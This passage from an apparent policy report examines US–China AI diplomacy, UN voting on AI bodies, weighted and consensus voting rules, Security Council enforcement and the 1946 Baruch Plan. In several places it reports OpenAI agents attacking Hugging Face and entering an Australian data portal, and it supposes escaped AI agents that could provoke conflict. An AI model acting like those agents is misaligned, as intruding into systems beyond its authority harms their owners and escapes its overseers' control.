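The United States is supposed to warn China, but at first it may not know that an attack came from an American company's agents. OpenAI needed a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to trace it to its own agents. A government depends on the company to tell it, and the September texts do not require companies to report anything. China would therefore probably make the first call, to ask whether the attack was American. In the first few days, the United States might honestly answer that it did not know, but a government that had ordered the attack would say the same.

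The Chinese official would also need to know whom to call, but neither text names an office at either end. Bessent and He set up the dialogue, but the US Treasury does not run American cyber defence, and a vice premier is unlikely to take emergency calls at night. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, asking "who sits at each end" and whether an incident means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

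A blackout would surely qualify as a serious incident. It is much less clear whether the channel covers agents that only read the power company's files, or a criminal in a third country who uses a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American hospital. The Chinese developer may know nothing about the hospital attack, and the Chinese government may see no reason to apologise for it.

If the Americans identify the agents, they can help most by sharing which servers the agents are using, how they operate and how to shut them down. But China could also learn from this how an unreleased American model attacks computer networks. China would have to describe the damage, which would reveal weaknesses in its power grid to a rival. Under the texts, each side decides how much to share.

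China would then have to decide whether to believe what it heard. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warned that governments that distrust each other could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation. The Straits Times reported that Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called an AI hotline "a step in the right direction" but could not see how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A government that did order an attack could blame runaway agents. Technical records from the laboratory would make an innocent explanation more believable, but the laboratory's lawyers and the American intelligence agencies might object to sending them to Beijing.

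Even if China believed a warning, that would solve only part of the problem. The texts do not commit the United States to switching off the agents or paying for the damage, nor do they commit China to hold off retaliating while the two sides investigate.

The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 shows that the practical gaps matter more than the missing definition. Their agreement said only that the line was for use "in time of emergency", without defining an emergency, but it specified the cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and the equipment at each end. The two governments used the line during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. Washington and Beijing could probably also manage without a precise definition of an incident, but they would need someone to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the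 Pentagon's request for a call between the two defence ministers. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). That work may help if an AI incident looks like an attack.

### Human involvement in military decisions

On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons.

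But his wording varied, from "any military decisions" to "major military actions" and finally to launching a "major military operation". If the agreement covers any military decision, a person has to take part each time a drone chooses a target. If it covers only the launch of a major operation, a commander could give the order and leave every later choice to machines. The meaning of "involved" is also unclear, since an officer who has five seconds to approve a computer's recommendation is involved in some sense.

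The Chinese account does not confirm any of these versions. Global Times (2026), citing the readout from China's state news agency, reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Xi's phrase about human control is broad enough to include weapons, and the presidents may have agreed on something that Chinese officials preferred not to publish. But Xi had used almost the same words in Washington in September, so they are weak evidence of a new agreement in Shenzhen.

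Bessent's account also calls for caution because American officials had twice that autumn described China as agreeing with them when China said something less definite. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that China shared his wish to leave AI as it was, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi instead spoke of a responsibility to manage the technology. The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Bessent may have reported the conversation accurately, but no other government can hold China to the commitment he described until Beijing publishes a similar one.

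Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the three issued a joint declaration that does not mention AI. Its four points, listed in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), concern UN reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons. The leaders promised to talk about reducing nuclear risks and to reform the UN so that it can respond better to "global challenges", which could include AI.

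The point about the court is less encouraging for supporters of an international AI inspectorate. The three leaders called state consent a principle "of paramount importance" and warned that the court and "other similar bodies" must not abuse their jurisdiction. They had criminal trials in mind, especially of state officials. But three of the five permanent members had jointly objected to an international body acting without a state's agreement, and they would probably object more strongly to one entering their AI laboratories.

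### The other 191 states

The objection other governments feel most directly is that a two-power bargain leaves them out. The incident channel connects only Washington and Beijing, so Australia would have learned nothing from it when OpenAI's agent entered Australia's data portal. The two powers could also agree on terms that suit them and harm others, such as dividing up export markets or reserving the right to build frontier AI for themselves.

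China would also find a private deal hard to reconcile with its objection to a few countries deciding how the world governs AI.

Supporters of a bilateral deal can reply that negotiations have to start somewhere, and that everyone benefits from preventing a runaway AI agent from starting a war between nuclear powers. They can add that non-nuclear states improved the NPT after the superpowers had drafted it. A US–China agreement could let other countries join, and the two governments could promise to pass incident warnings to any government whose systems were at risk.

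Most governments would have little to bargain with in a US–China deal to limit training runs, which weakens the comparison with the NPT. Non-nuclear states could win changes to that treaty in 1968 because it depended on them. If West Germany, Japan and Sweden had refused to renounce nuclear weapons, the superpowers would have gained very little from the agreement. A deal to limit American and Chinese training runs would need few other signatures at first. Other governments would gain some influence if developers began moving their data centres abroad to escape the limits, since the two powers would then need the host countries to join.

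But non-nuclear states said what they wanted before the superpowers drafted a treaty. The UN General Assembly asked for one in 1961 and set out principles for it in 1965, two years before the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts. Other governments could do the same for AI now, through the talks on common understandings that will follow the Global Dialogue. Washington and Beijing could ignore the result, but they would find it harder to open their treaty to other states later and claim that nobody had objected.

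### Two presidents and a trade truce

The talks also depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would "never have a problem" while they were both in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump has two years left in office. The talks begun under Biden lapsed after one round in Geneva, and Trump's successor could let the present ones lapse just as easily.

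The US–China AI dialogue could soon run into trouble. It is part of the same negotiations as the trade truce, which runs out on 10 January 2027 unless the two countries extend it. The Democrats, who take over Congress that month, have signalled that they will push for stricter controls on AI chips. The administration also tightened those controls on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China objected, but Xi still met Trump and called for cooperation on AI safety, so the dialogue has already survived one dispute over chips.

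One advantage of personal diplomacy is that a president can quickly overrule officials in either capital who have resisted sharing information for years. Analysts quoted by CBS News thought the September summit was important mainly for setting up working groups, which might keep meeting when the leaders fall out. Contacts outside government have lasted longer than the official talks. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* describes experts from both countries working through scenarios, comparing definitions of "loss of control" and discussing AI and nuclear weapons on the basis of the Lima statement. These experts cannot commit their governments, but they can prepare definitions for officials to use.

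### Talks without agreed limits

Supporters of a two-power bargain have yet to show that one is coming. American and Chinese presidents have discussed AI at at least five meetings since November 2023, but the two countries have published no limit on what a laboratory may train, test or release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks. But Chan thought that a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reported.

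In the interview where he announced the military agreement, Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government that sees its lead as its main protection will be reluctant to sign anything that might reduce it. China will also be reluctant to accept an agreement that keeps it behind.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends starting with a short list of narrowly defined risks that engineers can treat as technical problems. Each side would share the methods and tools it already uses. Red lines and restrictions on releasing models would come later, if at all, once the two sides had rebuilt a minimum of trust. Talks about export controls would proceed separately. Tsinghua CISS similarly suggests beginning with misuse by criminals and terrorists,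 because neither government gains when such groups use AI to attack infrastructure or make a pathogen.

This advice is sensible, and neither government would have to slow its own companies to follow it. For the same reason, success at this stage would be weak evidence that the two could agree on limits. A country can share its methods for detecting requests for help with bioweapons and still train the largest model it can afford. Such talks might continue for years while AI systems become far more capable, and both governments could cite them as a reason not to negotiate with anyone else.

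A better sign would be a small commitment that either side could catch the other breaking, such as a deadline for reporting an escaped AI agent. Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Tariffs and the trade truce will probably take up most of their time, but they could at least name the two offices that will answer the incident channel.

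## Voting rules: what majorities and consensus produce when a great power dissents

The United States and China hold about 90% of the known computing power for AI, but only 2 of the 193 votes in the General Assembly. The other members can outvote either or both of them on any recommendation. They have outvoted the United States on AI several times since late 2025, and Russia too. The table lists the Assembly's main decisions on AI, except those on autonomous weapons, with the votes for, against and abstaining in that order.

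| Date | Subject | Result | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Safe and trustworthy AI (US-led) | No vote | – |
| July 2024 | AI capacity-building (China-led) | No vote | – |
| December 2024 | Military AI | 159–2–5 | North Korea, Russia |
| August 2025 | Creation of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue | No vote | – |
| Late 2025 | Military AI | Passed | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
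| February 2026 | Appointment of the Panel's members | 117–2–2 | Paraguay, United States |
| November 2026 | Support for the Panel and the Dialogue (Russian draft, committee stage) | 79–57–47 | 57 states, mostly Western |

### Resolutions that passed without a vote

The Assembly adopts a text without a vote if no member asks for one. The record then doesn't show which governments supported the text and which merely accepted it.

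The General Assembly adopted both the US-led resolution of March 2024 and the China-led resolution of July 2024 by consensus. More than 120 other states, including China, backed the American text, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). The United States in turn supported China's text, which had the backing of 140 states according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Each power could easily support the other's text because both were recommendations and placed no requirements on AI laboratories.

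The resolution that created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue also passed without a vote, in August 2025, seven months into Trump's second term. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the European Union was pleased by the consensus. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but still demanded help with skills and access.

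At the same meeting, the American delegate asked for a vote on a routine text about UN cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it. She could have done the same to the AI resolution but stayed silent, which did not amount to support. Washington may have thought that a panel without powers was not worth a fight, or it may not yet have decided its position on UN discussions of AI.

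### The American votes against

The United States did ask for a vote six months later, when the Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members. Its delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. According to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, Lauren Lovelace of the American mission also called the selection opaque and said her government would not hand authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

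Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted yes alongside China and Russia.

Of the Assembly's 193 members, 72 did not take part in the vote. The Assembly counts only votes for and against, so absences and abstentions do not affect the result. The 117 votes in favour were 98% of the votes counted and 61% of the membership.

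The American objection did not change the Panel's membership. Members serve in a personal capacity, so the Assembly could appoint two Americans even though their government voted against the list. But the vote did not make the American government any more likely to give the Panel money or data. Because the Panel can only request information, it depends more on governments' cooperation than on votes in the Assembly.

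The United States had already begun to vote against resolutions on military AI. In 2024 it supported one that only Russia and North Korea opposed. In 2025 it joined those two in opposing a similar resolution, which it said risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. That year it also opposed a resolution on the dangers of building AI into the systems that control nuclear weapons. The previous administration had agreed with China in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new vote probably reflects distrust of the UN more than a wish to let machines decide.

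### Why Western states opposed a text supporting the Panel

On 24 November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions and includes every member state, approved Russia's draft resolution supporting the Panel and the Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, 72news.ru reported. The states in favour included China, India, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Qatar. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) cites a UN press release that puts the vote at 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions. Russian media reported 42 abstentions, which would not change the outcome.

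Many of the 57 had welcomed these two bodies a year earlier. Japan, which voted no, helps fund the Panel, as do Germany and Spain. Ireland spoke against the draft on behalf of the European Union.

Their objections were mostly about procedure. Ireland said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Passing a resolution now could give its sponsors an agreed text to quote when the Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Russia replied that the draft did not duplicate any existing process.

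The text also had content that Western governments could dislike. According to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a Russian state media report, it opposed the monopolisation of AI by a small group of countries and corporations and called for wider access for developing countries. Most of those corporations are American. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

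Russia's sponsorship surely mattered as well, though the reported statements do not mention it. Few European governments would want to give Russia a diplomatic success during its war in Ukraine. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, used the result to argue that supporters wanted a digital future free from dictation by "a handful of states and corporations".

But it would be wrong to treat the 79 as Russia's followers. Cuba said that developing countries needed a real role in making the rules for AI, a position close to Guterres's. Mexico voted in favour but asked members to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies. India voted in favour nine months after joining the American supply-chain coalition, Pax Silica. Zambia abstained because poor countries had no secure funding to attend the Dialogue's second session, a problem the resolution would not solve.

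The procedural complaint has some force. If a narrow majority can give the Panel new political guidance every autumn, its scientists will find it harder to look independent, and the governments that fund their work may lose interest. But European states weaken their case by wanting the UN to speak for everyone on AI and then objecting when most of those voting adopt wording they dislike.

The full Assembly was due to take up the draft in December, but no result had appeared by early that month. All 193 states can vote in both the committee and the plenary, so a reversal would be surprising.

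### When 79 votes are enough

The draft received 79 of the 136 votes cast for or against it, or 58%. That is comfortably above the 69 needed for a simple majority but 12 short of the 91 needed for a two-thirds majority.

The Assembly needs only a simple majority to praise an AI body or recommend that it do more, but two-thirds to approve a budget. The same 79 states could therefore call for a larger UN office on AI but be unable to fund it if the same 57 opposed the budget.

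Opponents can also try to raise the threshold to two-thirds, since a simple majority can add a category to the list of questions that require it. If the 57 states that voted against Russia's draft had won over 23 of the 47 that abstained, they could have passed such a motion by 80 votes to 79. No one seems to have proposed one, and states that abstain on a text often prefer to avoid a procedural fight over it.

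For a decade, the United States used a two-thirds requirement to keep the government in Beijing from taking China's seat at the UN. The General Assembly adopted the requirement in 1961 at American urging. In 1970 a majority voted to seat Beijing, by 51 to 49, but fell short of the 67 votes needed. The next year the Assembly rejected the American motion to keep the requirement, by 59 to 55, and then seated Beijing by 76 to 35. Chinese diplomats who now recommend UN majorities for AI have good reason to remember that a procedural vote can decide the outcome.

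### Autonomous weapons under the consensus rule

Under a consensus rule, any participating state can block a text by objecting. Consensus still requires slightly less than unanimous support, because a state that dislikes a text can stay silent and let it pass.

The consensus rule has had its longest test on AI in talks about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. States have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The CCW has 128 parties and works by consensus. The General Assembly has also voted on autonomous weapons, passing its first resolution in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4 and another a year later by 166 to 3. In October 2026 its disarmament committee approved a new one with 163 states in favour, according to the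 headline of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

The CCW's parties met in Geneva in November 2026 for a Review Conference, which they hold about every five years. Guterres had wanted them to finish a binding agreement by the end of that year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on one, with a one-year deadline, and around 100 countries supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

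Russia did the most to obstruct the meeting. Diplomats told the Greek news site InfoCom that its objections to the rules of procedure led to some formal sessions being cancelled. Delegates spent the last night arguing over a few words, and the session ended shortly before five in the morning on 21 November. Three days later Russia won its vote in New York for a resolution on the UN's central role in AI. The two positions do not formally conflict, because the New York text excludes military uses, but a government that wants the UN at the centre of AI rules might have been expected to allow UN rule-making on military uses too.

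The conference agreed on a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a blog post based on the Guardian's report. A group of government experts has two years to develop the instrument and will also recommend its legal form. 72news.ru reported that the discussion had been put off until 2028, which is misleading because the work continues and should finish that year.

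Observers disagreed on whether this was a failure. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) has a roughly accurate title, since after twelve years of talks the parties agreed to write a text but not on whether it would be binding.

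China's position is less clear than the American or Russian one. In 2018 it told the CCW's expert group that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that the ban would have covered almost nothing. Its definition included only weapons that nobody can stop once they have started and that learn in ways that exceed human expectations, which few generals would want. China then abstained on the Assembly's 2023 resolution. The consensus rule suits such a government because it can speak in favour of a treaty while others block it.

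A vote in Geneva would probably have favored binding rules. If the 100 or so supporters of such rules were all parties to the CCW, they made up more than three-quarters of its 128 members. But the three main opponents would not have had to join the resulting treaty, and they make or use many of the weapons it would cover. The consensus rule kept those three in the talks by ensuring that nothing could be adopted without their agreement.

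### Taking a blocked text to the Assembly

States that lose patience with consensus can move the negotiation to another forum. Some observers and former military officers suggested this after the Geneva meeting, InfoCom reported. Canada did this with landmines in the 1990s.

The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, passed by majority vote after failing to win consensus. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final draft at a UN conference in March 2013 that required consensus. Within days, supporters took the same draft to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with China and Russia abstaining. The United States voted in favour and signed that September, but the Senate never approved the treaty and Trump renounced the signature in 2019. China joined the treaty in 2020.

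A great power's vote on the treaty text was a poor guide to what it did later. One power voted for the treaty but stayed out, while another abstained and later joined. Majority voting let supporters adopt the treaty over three states' objections, but they still needed a draft worth joining. Years of consensus talks had produced one that most exporters could accept.

Majorities have had less success when they write a text over the objections of the states it is meant to restrain. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed states boycotted the talks, and none of them has joined. A frontier AI treaty drafted by the 191 UN members other than the United States and China would start without the two states it was most meant to restrain, much as the nuclear ban did.

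### Votes in proportion to money or capability

Several international organisations give some members more votes than others. The best known is the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble. Each member pays in a quota, which roughly reflects the size and openness of its economy, and gets one vote for every 100,000 units of that quota, measured in the Fund's accounting currency. Members also share equally in a pool of "basic votes", about 5.5% of the total.

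The International Monetary Fund's voting system gives the United States about 16.5% of the votes and China about 6%. Ordinary decisions need a majority of the votes cast, but the biggest ones, such as changing the quotas, need 85% of all votes, so the United States can block them alone and China cannot. In 2010 the members agreed to raise China's share, but the change took effect only in January 2016, after the US Congress approved it.

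The effect of a similar rule for AI would depend on which measure the members used to allocate votes. The next table shows how four measures would divide the votes, and who could block a decision that needed 85% of them. The shares of computing power and notable models are the Scientific Panel's figures for 2025.

| Votes in proportion to | United States | China | Other 191 states | Could block alone | Could the other 191 block together? |
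|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership (one each) | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99% | No single state | Yes |
| Computing power | 75% | 15% | 10% | United States | No |
| Notable AI models | 55% | 33% | 12% | United States, China | No |
| Share of the UN's regular budget | 22% | 20% | 58% | United States, China | Yes |

If votes were allocated by computing power, China would narrowly miss a blocking share, because the other members would hold exactly the 85% required. China would be very unlikely to accept a rule that gave its rival a veto and left it without one, especially when American export controls help to keep its share down. Allocating votes by number of notable models would give China a veto, but countries other than the two powers would still lack one. Under either measure, the United States and China together would hold more than 85% of the votes and could pass anything they agreed on.

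Weighting votes by contributions to the UN budget would give the United States and China nearly equal shares, since the UN bases contributions mainly on national income. The other states could also protect themselves if they voted together. But budget contributions have little to do with AI, and an American negotiator would ask why the United States should accept only a tenth more votes than China when it has five times the computing power.

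Giving computing power less weight in the vote helps smaller states only up to a point. Suppose members split half the votes equally and the other half in proportion to computing power. The United States would have about 38%, China 8% and everyone else 54%. The other 191 states could then outvote the two powers on decisions that needed a simple majority, but only if almost all of them agreed. The United States alone could still block any decision that needed a two-thirds majority.

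Counting computing power would also reward governments with votes for building data centres, which the organisation might one day have to limit. Fixed shares, revised every ten years or so, would weaken this incentive, but they would soon be out of date in a field that moves this fast.

### Reserved seats and double majorities

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives the advanced countries seats on its Board of Governors instead of extra votes. The outgoing Board designates 13 of the 35 members, mainly for being the most advanced in nuclear technology in the world or in their region, and the agency's member states elect the other 22. In practice the United States and China always have seats. Each governor has one vote, and none has a veto.

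The IAEA Board can and does outvote great powers. In June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, the rules on inspecting and accounting for nuclear material, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. China and Russia both voted against. But the decision concerned another country, and it is less clear that either would accept the same voting rule for a decision about itself.

An AI board on this model would be fairly easy to fill. The United States and China would qualify on any measure of capability, and regional seats would bring in countries such as Brazil or South Africa that have few frontier developers of their own. A permanent seat would also guarantee access to the board's papers. But 18 of the 35 governors could make an ordinary decision that both powers opposed, so the two would want any decision affecting their laboratories to require more than a simple majority.

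A double majority requires separate agreement from two groups. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, the parties can decide by a two-thirds vote to speed up the phase-out of a chemical the treaty already controls, provided that the two-thirds includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision binds every party, including those that voted no. The United States and China have both accepted this rule.

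The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure, which lets a double majority tighten controls on listed chemicals for every party, is probably the best precedent for binding AI rules that can keep up with the technology. But the parties have in practice settled these changes by consensus, so neither power has been outvoted. They also knew which chemicals the treaty covered when they joined, and adding new ones takes an amendment that binds only the states that ratify it. An AI treaty could copy this arrangement by letting a double majority update a testing method or a reporting deadline, while requiring fresh consent for any new limit on training.

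### Rules that Washington and Beijing might accept

The current American administration would reject any rule that let other states regulate American AI, but its successors might be more selective. The dispute over the UN budget in the 1980s suggests what they would ask for. In 1985 Congress voted to cut American payments to the UN unless members' votes on the budget were weighted by their contributions. The General Assembly kept equal votes, but agreed in December 1986 that the committee which reviews the budget in outline should work by consensus. The United States accepted this arrangement, which gave it a chance to object.

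China praises equal standing but has not always practised it, and it seems to object to weighted voting most strongly when other countries hold the most votes. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded and which opened in Beijing in 2016, allocates votes mainly by members' shares in its capital. China has about 26% of the votes, and the bank's most important decisions need 75%, so China can block them alone, much as the United States can at the IMF.

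The United States and China would most likely insist on consensus or a blocking share of votes for any rule that bound their own companies. Majority voting is more feasible for lesser decisions. The governing council of ICAO, the civil aviation body, adopts standards by a two-thirds vote, and both countries accept this because any state can opt out by giving notice. An AI body could adopt testing standards the same way, and states that opted out would at least have to do so publicly.

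Some functions should not depend on a vote. If an AI agent escaped from a laboratory, a secretariat that needed consensus before warning 193 governments would be useless, and waiting for a majority would be little better. The founding treaty could instruct the secretariat to pass on any warning it received. Both powers might object to the wording during negotiations, but neither could delay an alert once the treaty was in force.

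### What smaller states would lose

Consensus helps small states less than its formal equality suggests. Dominica can block a text as easily as the United States can, but a poor country that blocks alone faces pressure from every government that wanted the text, including its lenders and suppliers. Russia could bear that pressure in Geneva, but most of the states that want access to AI could not bear it for long. They would also usually be the ones asking for a decision, so a right to prevent decisions is worth less to them.

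Weighted voting makes the loss more visible, and the loss can grow. When the IMF began work in the 1940s, basic votes made up about 11% of the total. Each member's number of basic votes was fixed while quotas kept rising, so the share of basic votes had fallen to about 2% by the early 2000s. The members later tripled the basic votes and set them as a fixed percentage of the total, so that their share could no longer shrink. States that accepted weighted voting in an AI body would need the same protection from the start, because computing power is growing much faster than any country's IMF quota ever did.

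Equal votes are worth keeping for decisions a majority can make by itself, such as the Panel's membership and the Dialogue's agenda. But a small state negotiating a binding treaty might reasonably trade some voting power for terms that the United States and China cannot later take away, such as a right to receive incident warnings and safety test results. The 117 states that voted to appoint the Panel won easily, but they still have no access to unpublished safety test results.

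## The Security Council veto and the enforcement of AI rules

A majority in the General Assembly can adopt rules on AI, but it cannot make a powerful state obey them. Suppose inspectors from an AI treaty's agency report that a member has secretly trained a model above the agreed limit. The agency could publish the finding, stop giving the member technical help and suspend its vote. A country with its own chips and laboratories could withstand these penalties. An embargo binding on all states would hurt more, but only the Security Council can order one, and any permanent member can veto it.

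### How violations reach the Council

Under existing arms treaties, the hardest cases go to the Council. The IAEA's statute lets its board cut off a member's nuclear assistance and requires the board to report violations to the Council. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, a member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Council. The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, cannot enforce its own judgments, but Article 94 of the UN Charter lets a state that has won a case ask the Council to enforce the judgment.

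In June 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming Nicaraguan rebels and mining the country's harbours. The United States refused to comply, so Nicaragua turned to the Security Council. In October, eleven of the Council's fifteen members voted for a resolution calling for full compliance, but the United States vetoed it. A country that won a case against the United States or China over AI could expect a similar veto.

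The Charter's wording is a smaller obstacle to enforcing AI rules than getting the votes in the Security Council. *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), a study by the independent group Security Council Report, points out that the Charter's rules apply regardless of the technology. In 2014 the Council declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace, which is a precedent for treating a runaway AI system as one. Article 41 also allows the Council to interrupt "other means of communication". Some lawyers think this covers digital networks, in which case the Council could order states to cut a country's data centres off from the internet.

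A permanent member can use its veto to protect friendly states as well as itself. The United States has vetoed dozens of resolutions critical of Israel, and Russia vetoed more than a dozen on Syria during the civil war there. If the Council were to enforce AI rules, a government that hosted American companies' data centres might expect the same protection from the United States, and one that relied on Chinese chips might expect it from China.

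This protection has one gap, at least on paper. A party to a dispute must abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement, including votes to investigate it. If Australia took the United States to the Council over the OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government website, the United States would therefore have no right to veto an investigation. But members have rarely applied this rule in recent decades. The accused country can also claim that the matter is a "situation" rather than a "dispute", or ask an ally with a permanent seat to cast the veto.

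### Voting power on the Council

The Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf published in 1965, measures how much power a voting rule gives each member. It is based on every group of members whose votes could pass a resolution. A member is decisive in a group if the resolution would fail without that member's vote. Each member's score is the number of groups in which it is decisive, as a share of the total for all members.

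A winning group on the Council must include all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected ones. There are 848 such groups, of which 210 have exactly four elected members, 252 have five, and 386 have six or more. Each permanent member is decisive in all 848. An elected member is decisive only in the 84 groups that include it and exactly three of the other nine elected members.

| | Times decisive | Share of the total |
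|---|---|---|
| Each permanent member | 848 | 16.7% |
| Each elected member | 84 | 1.7% |
| All five permanent members | 4,240 | 83.5% |
| All ten elected members | 840 | 16.5% |

By this measure, a permanent member has about ten times the power of an elected one. If any nine votes were enough and there were no veto, each member would have 6.7% of the power, and there would be 9,949 winning groups. The veto rules out more than nine-tenths of those groups.

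This version of the index assumes that every member votes either yes or no. But a permanent member can also abstain, which lets a resolution pass without its support. China and Russia did so in March 2011, when the Council authorised military action in Libya by ten votes to none. Because only three permanent members voted in favour, the resolution needed votes from six elected members, rather than the four needed when all five permanent members vote yes. The Council can therefore act somewhat more often than the index suggests, and its elected members matter a little more.

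The index also treats all groups as equally likely, although the United States, Britain and France usually vote together. It doesn't count sources of influence outside the chamber either, such as an aid budget or an army. It still shows that the ten elected members can achieve little for AI rules without the permanent five.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The United States was the first country to try to exempt the control of a technology from the veto. In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the General Assembly used its first resolution to set up a UN Atomic Energy Commission, which would propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons. The commission consisted of the Council's members, eleven at the time, and Canada.

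By March, American officials and scientists had drafted the Acheson–Lilienthal report. Dean Acheson was under secretary of state, David Lilienthal ran a large public power company, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas. They thought inspectors alone could not police national atomic industries, because the same plants could make reactor fuel or bombs. They wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and the dangerous plants. Any such plant in national hands would then break the agreement, so inspectors would not have to guess a government's intentions.

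President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal. Baruch kept the international authority and added penalties. Under the plan he announced on 14 June 1946, the authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and would license and inspect the rest. A state that built a bomb, seized one of the authority's plants or obstructed its staff would face swift punishment. Permanent members could not veto that punishment but would keep their veto on other subjects.

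The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when the system of control was working. The Soviet Union would therefore have to open its mines and factories to foreigners while the Americans still had the bomb and knew how to build more.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order five days later. A treaty would ban atomic weapons first, and states would destroy their stocks within three months of its entry into force. Within six months, each government would pass laws to punish violators. Negotiators would discuss international control separately, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had atomic weapons to destroy, and it would have had no way to check that Soviet scientists were not building a bomb. In December the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, conceded that the veto would not apply to inspectors' daily work,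 but Moscow still wanted it to apply when the Council decided on punishment.

On 30 December 1946 the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report went to the Security Council, where on 22 June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution to approve the commission's proposals. The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in August 1949.

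Historians disagree about why the Baruch Plan failed, but some blame Baruch's penalties for violators. Acheson later wrote that the penalties added nothing useful and made Soviet acceptance almost impossible. Punishing a great power would have meant war under any voting rule, so the Americans were insisting on a right to punish that they could hardly have used.

Others think Joseph Stalin would have refused any version of the plan. He had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945 and did not want foreigners inspecting Soviet industry. The Americans were arguably also at fault, because their plan preserved their monopoly during the transition and they tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, while the commission was meeting. The Soviet government also had reason to expect to be outvoted in the new authority, since most UN members were then closer to Washington.

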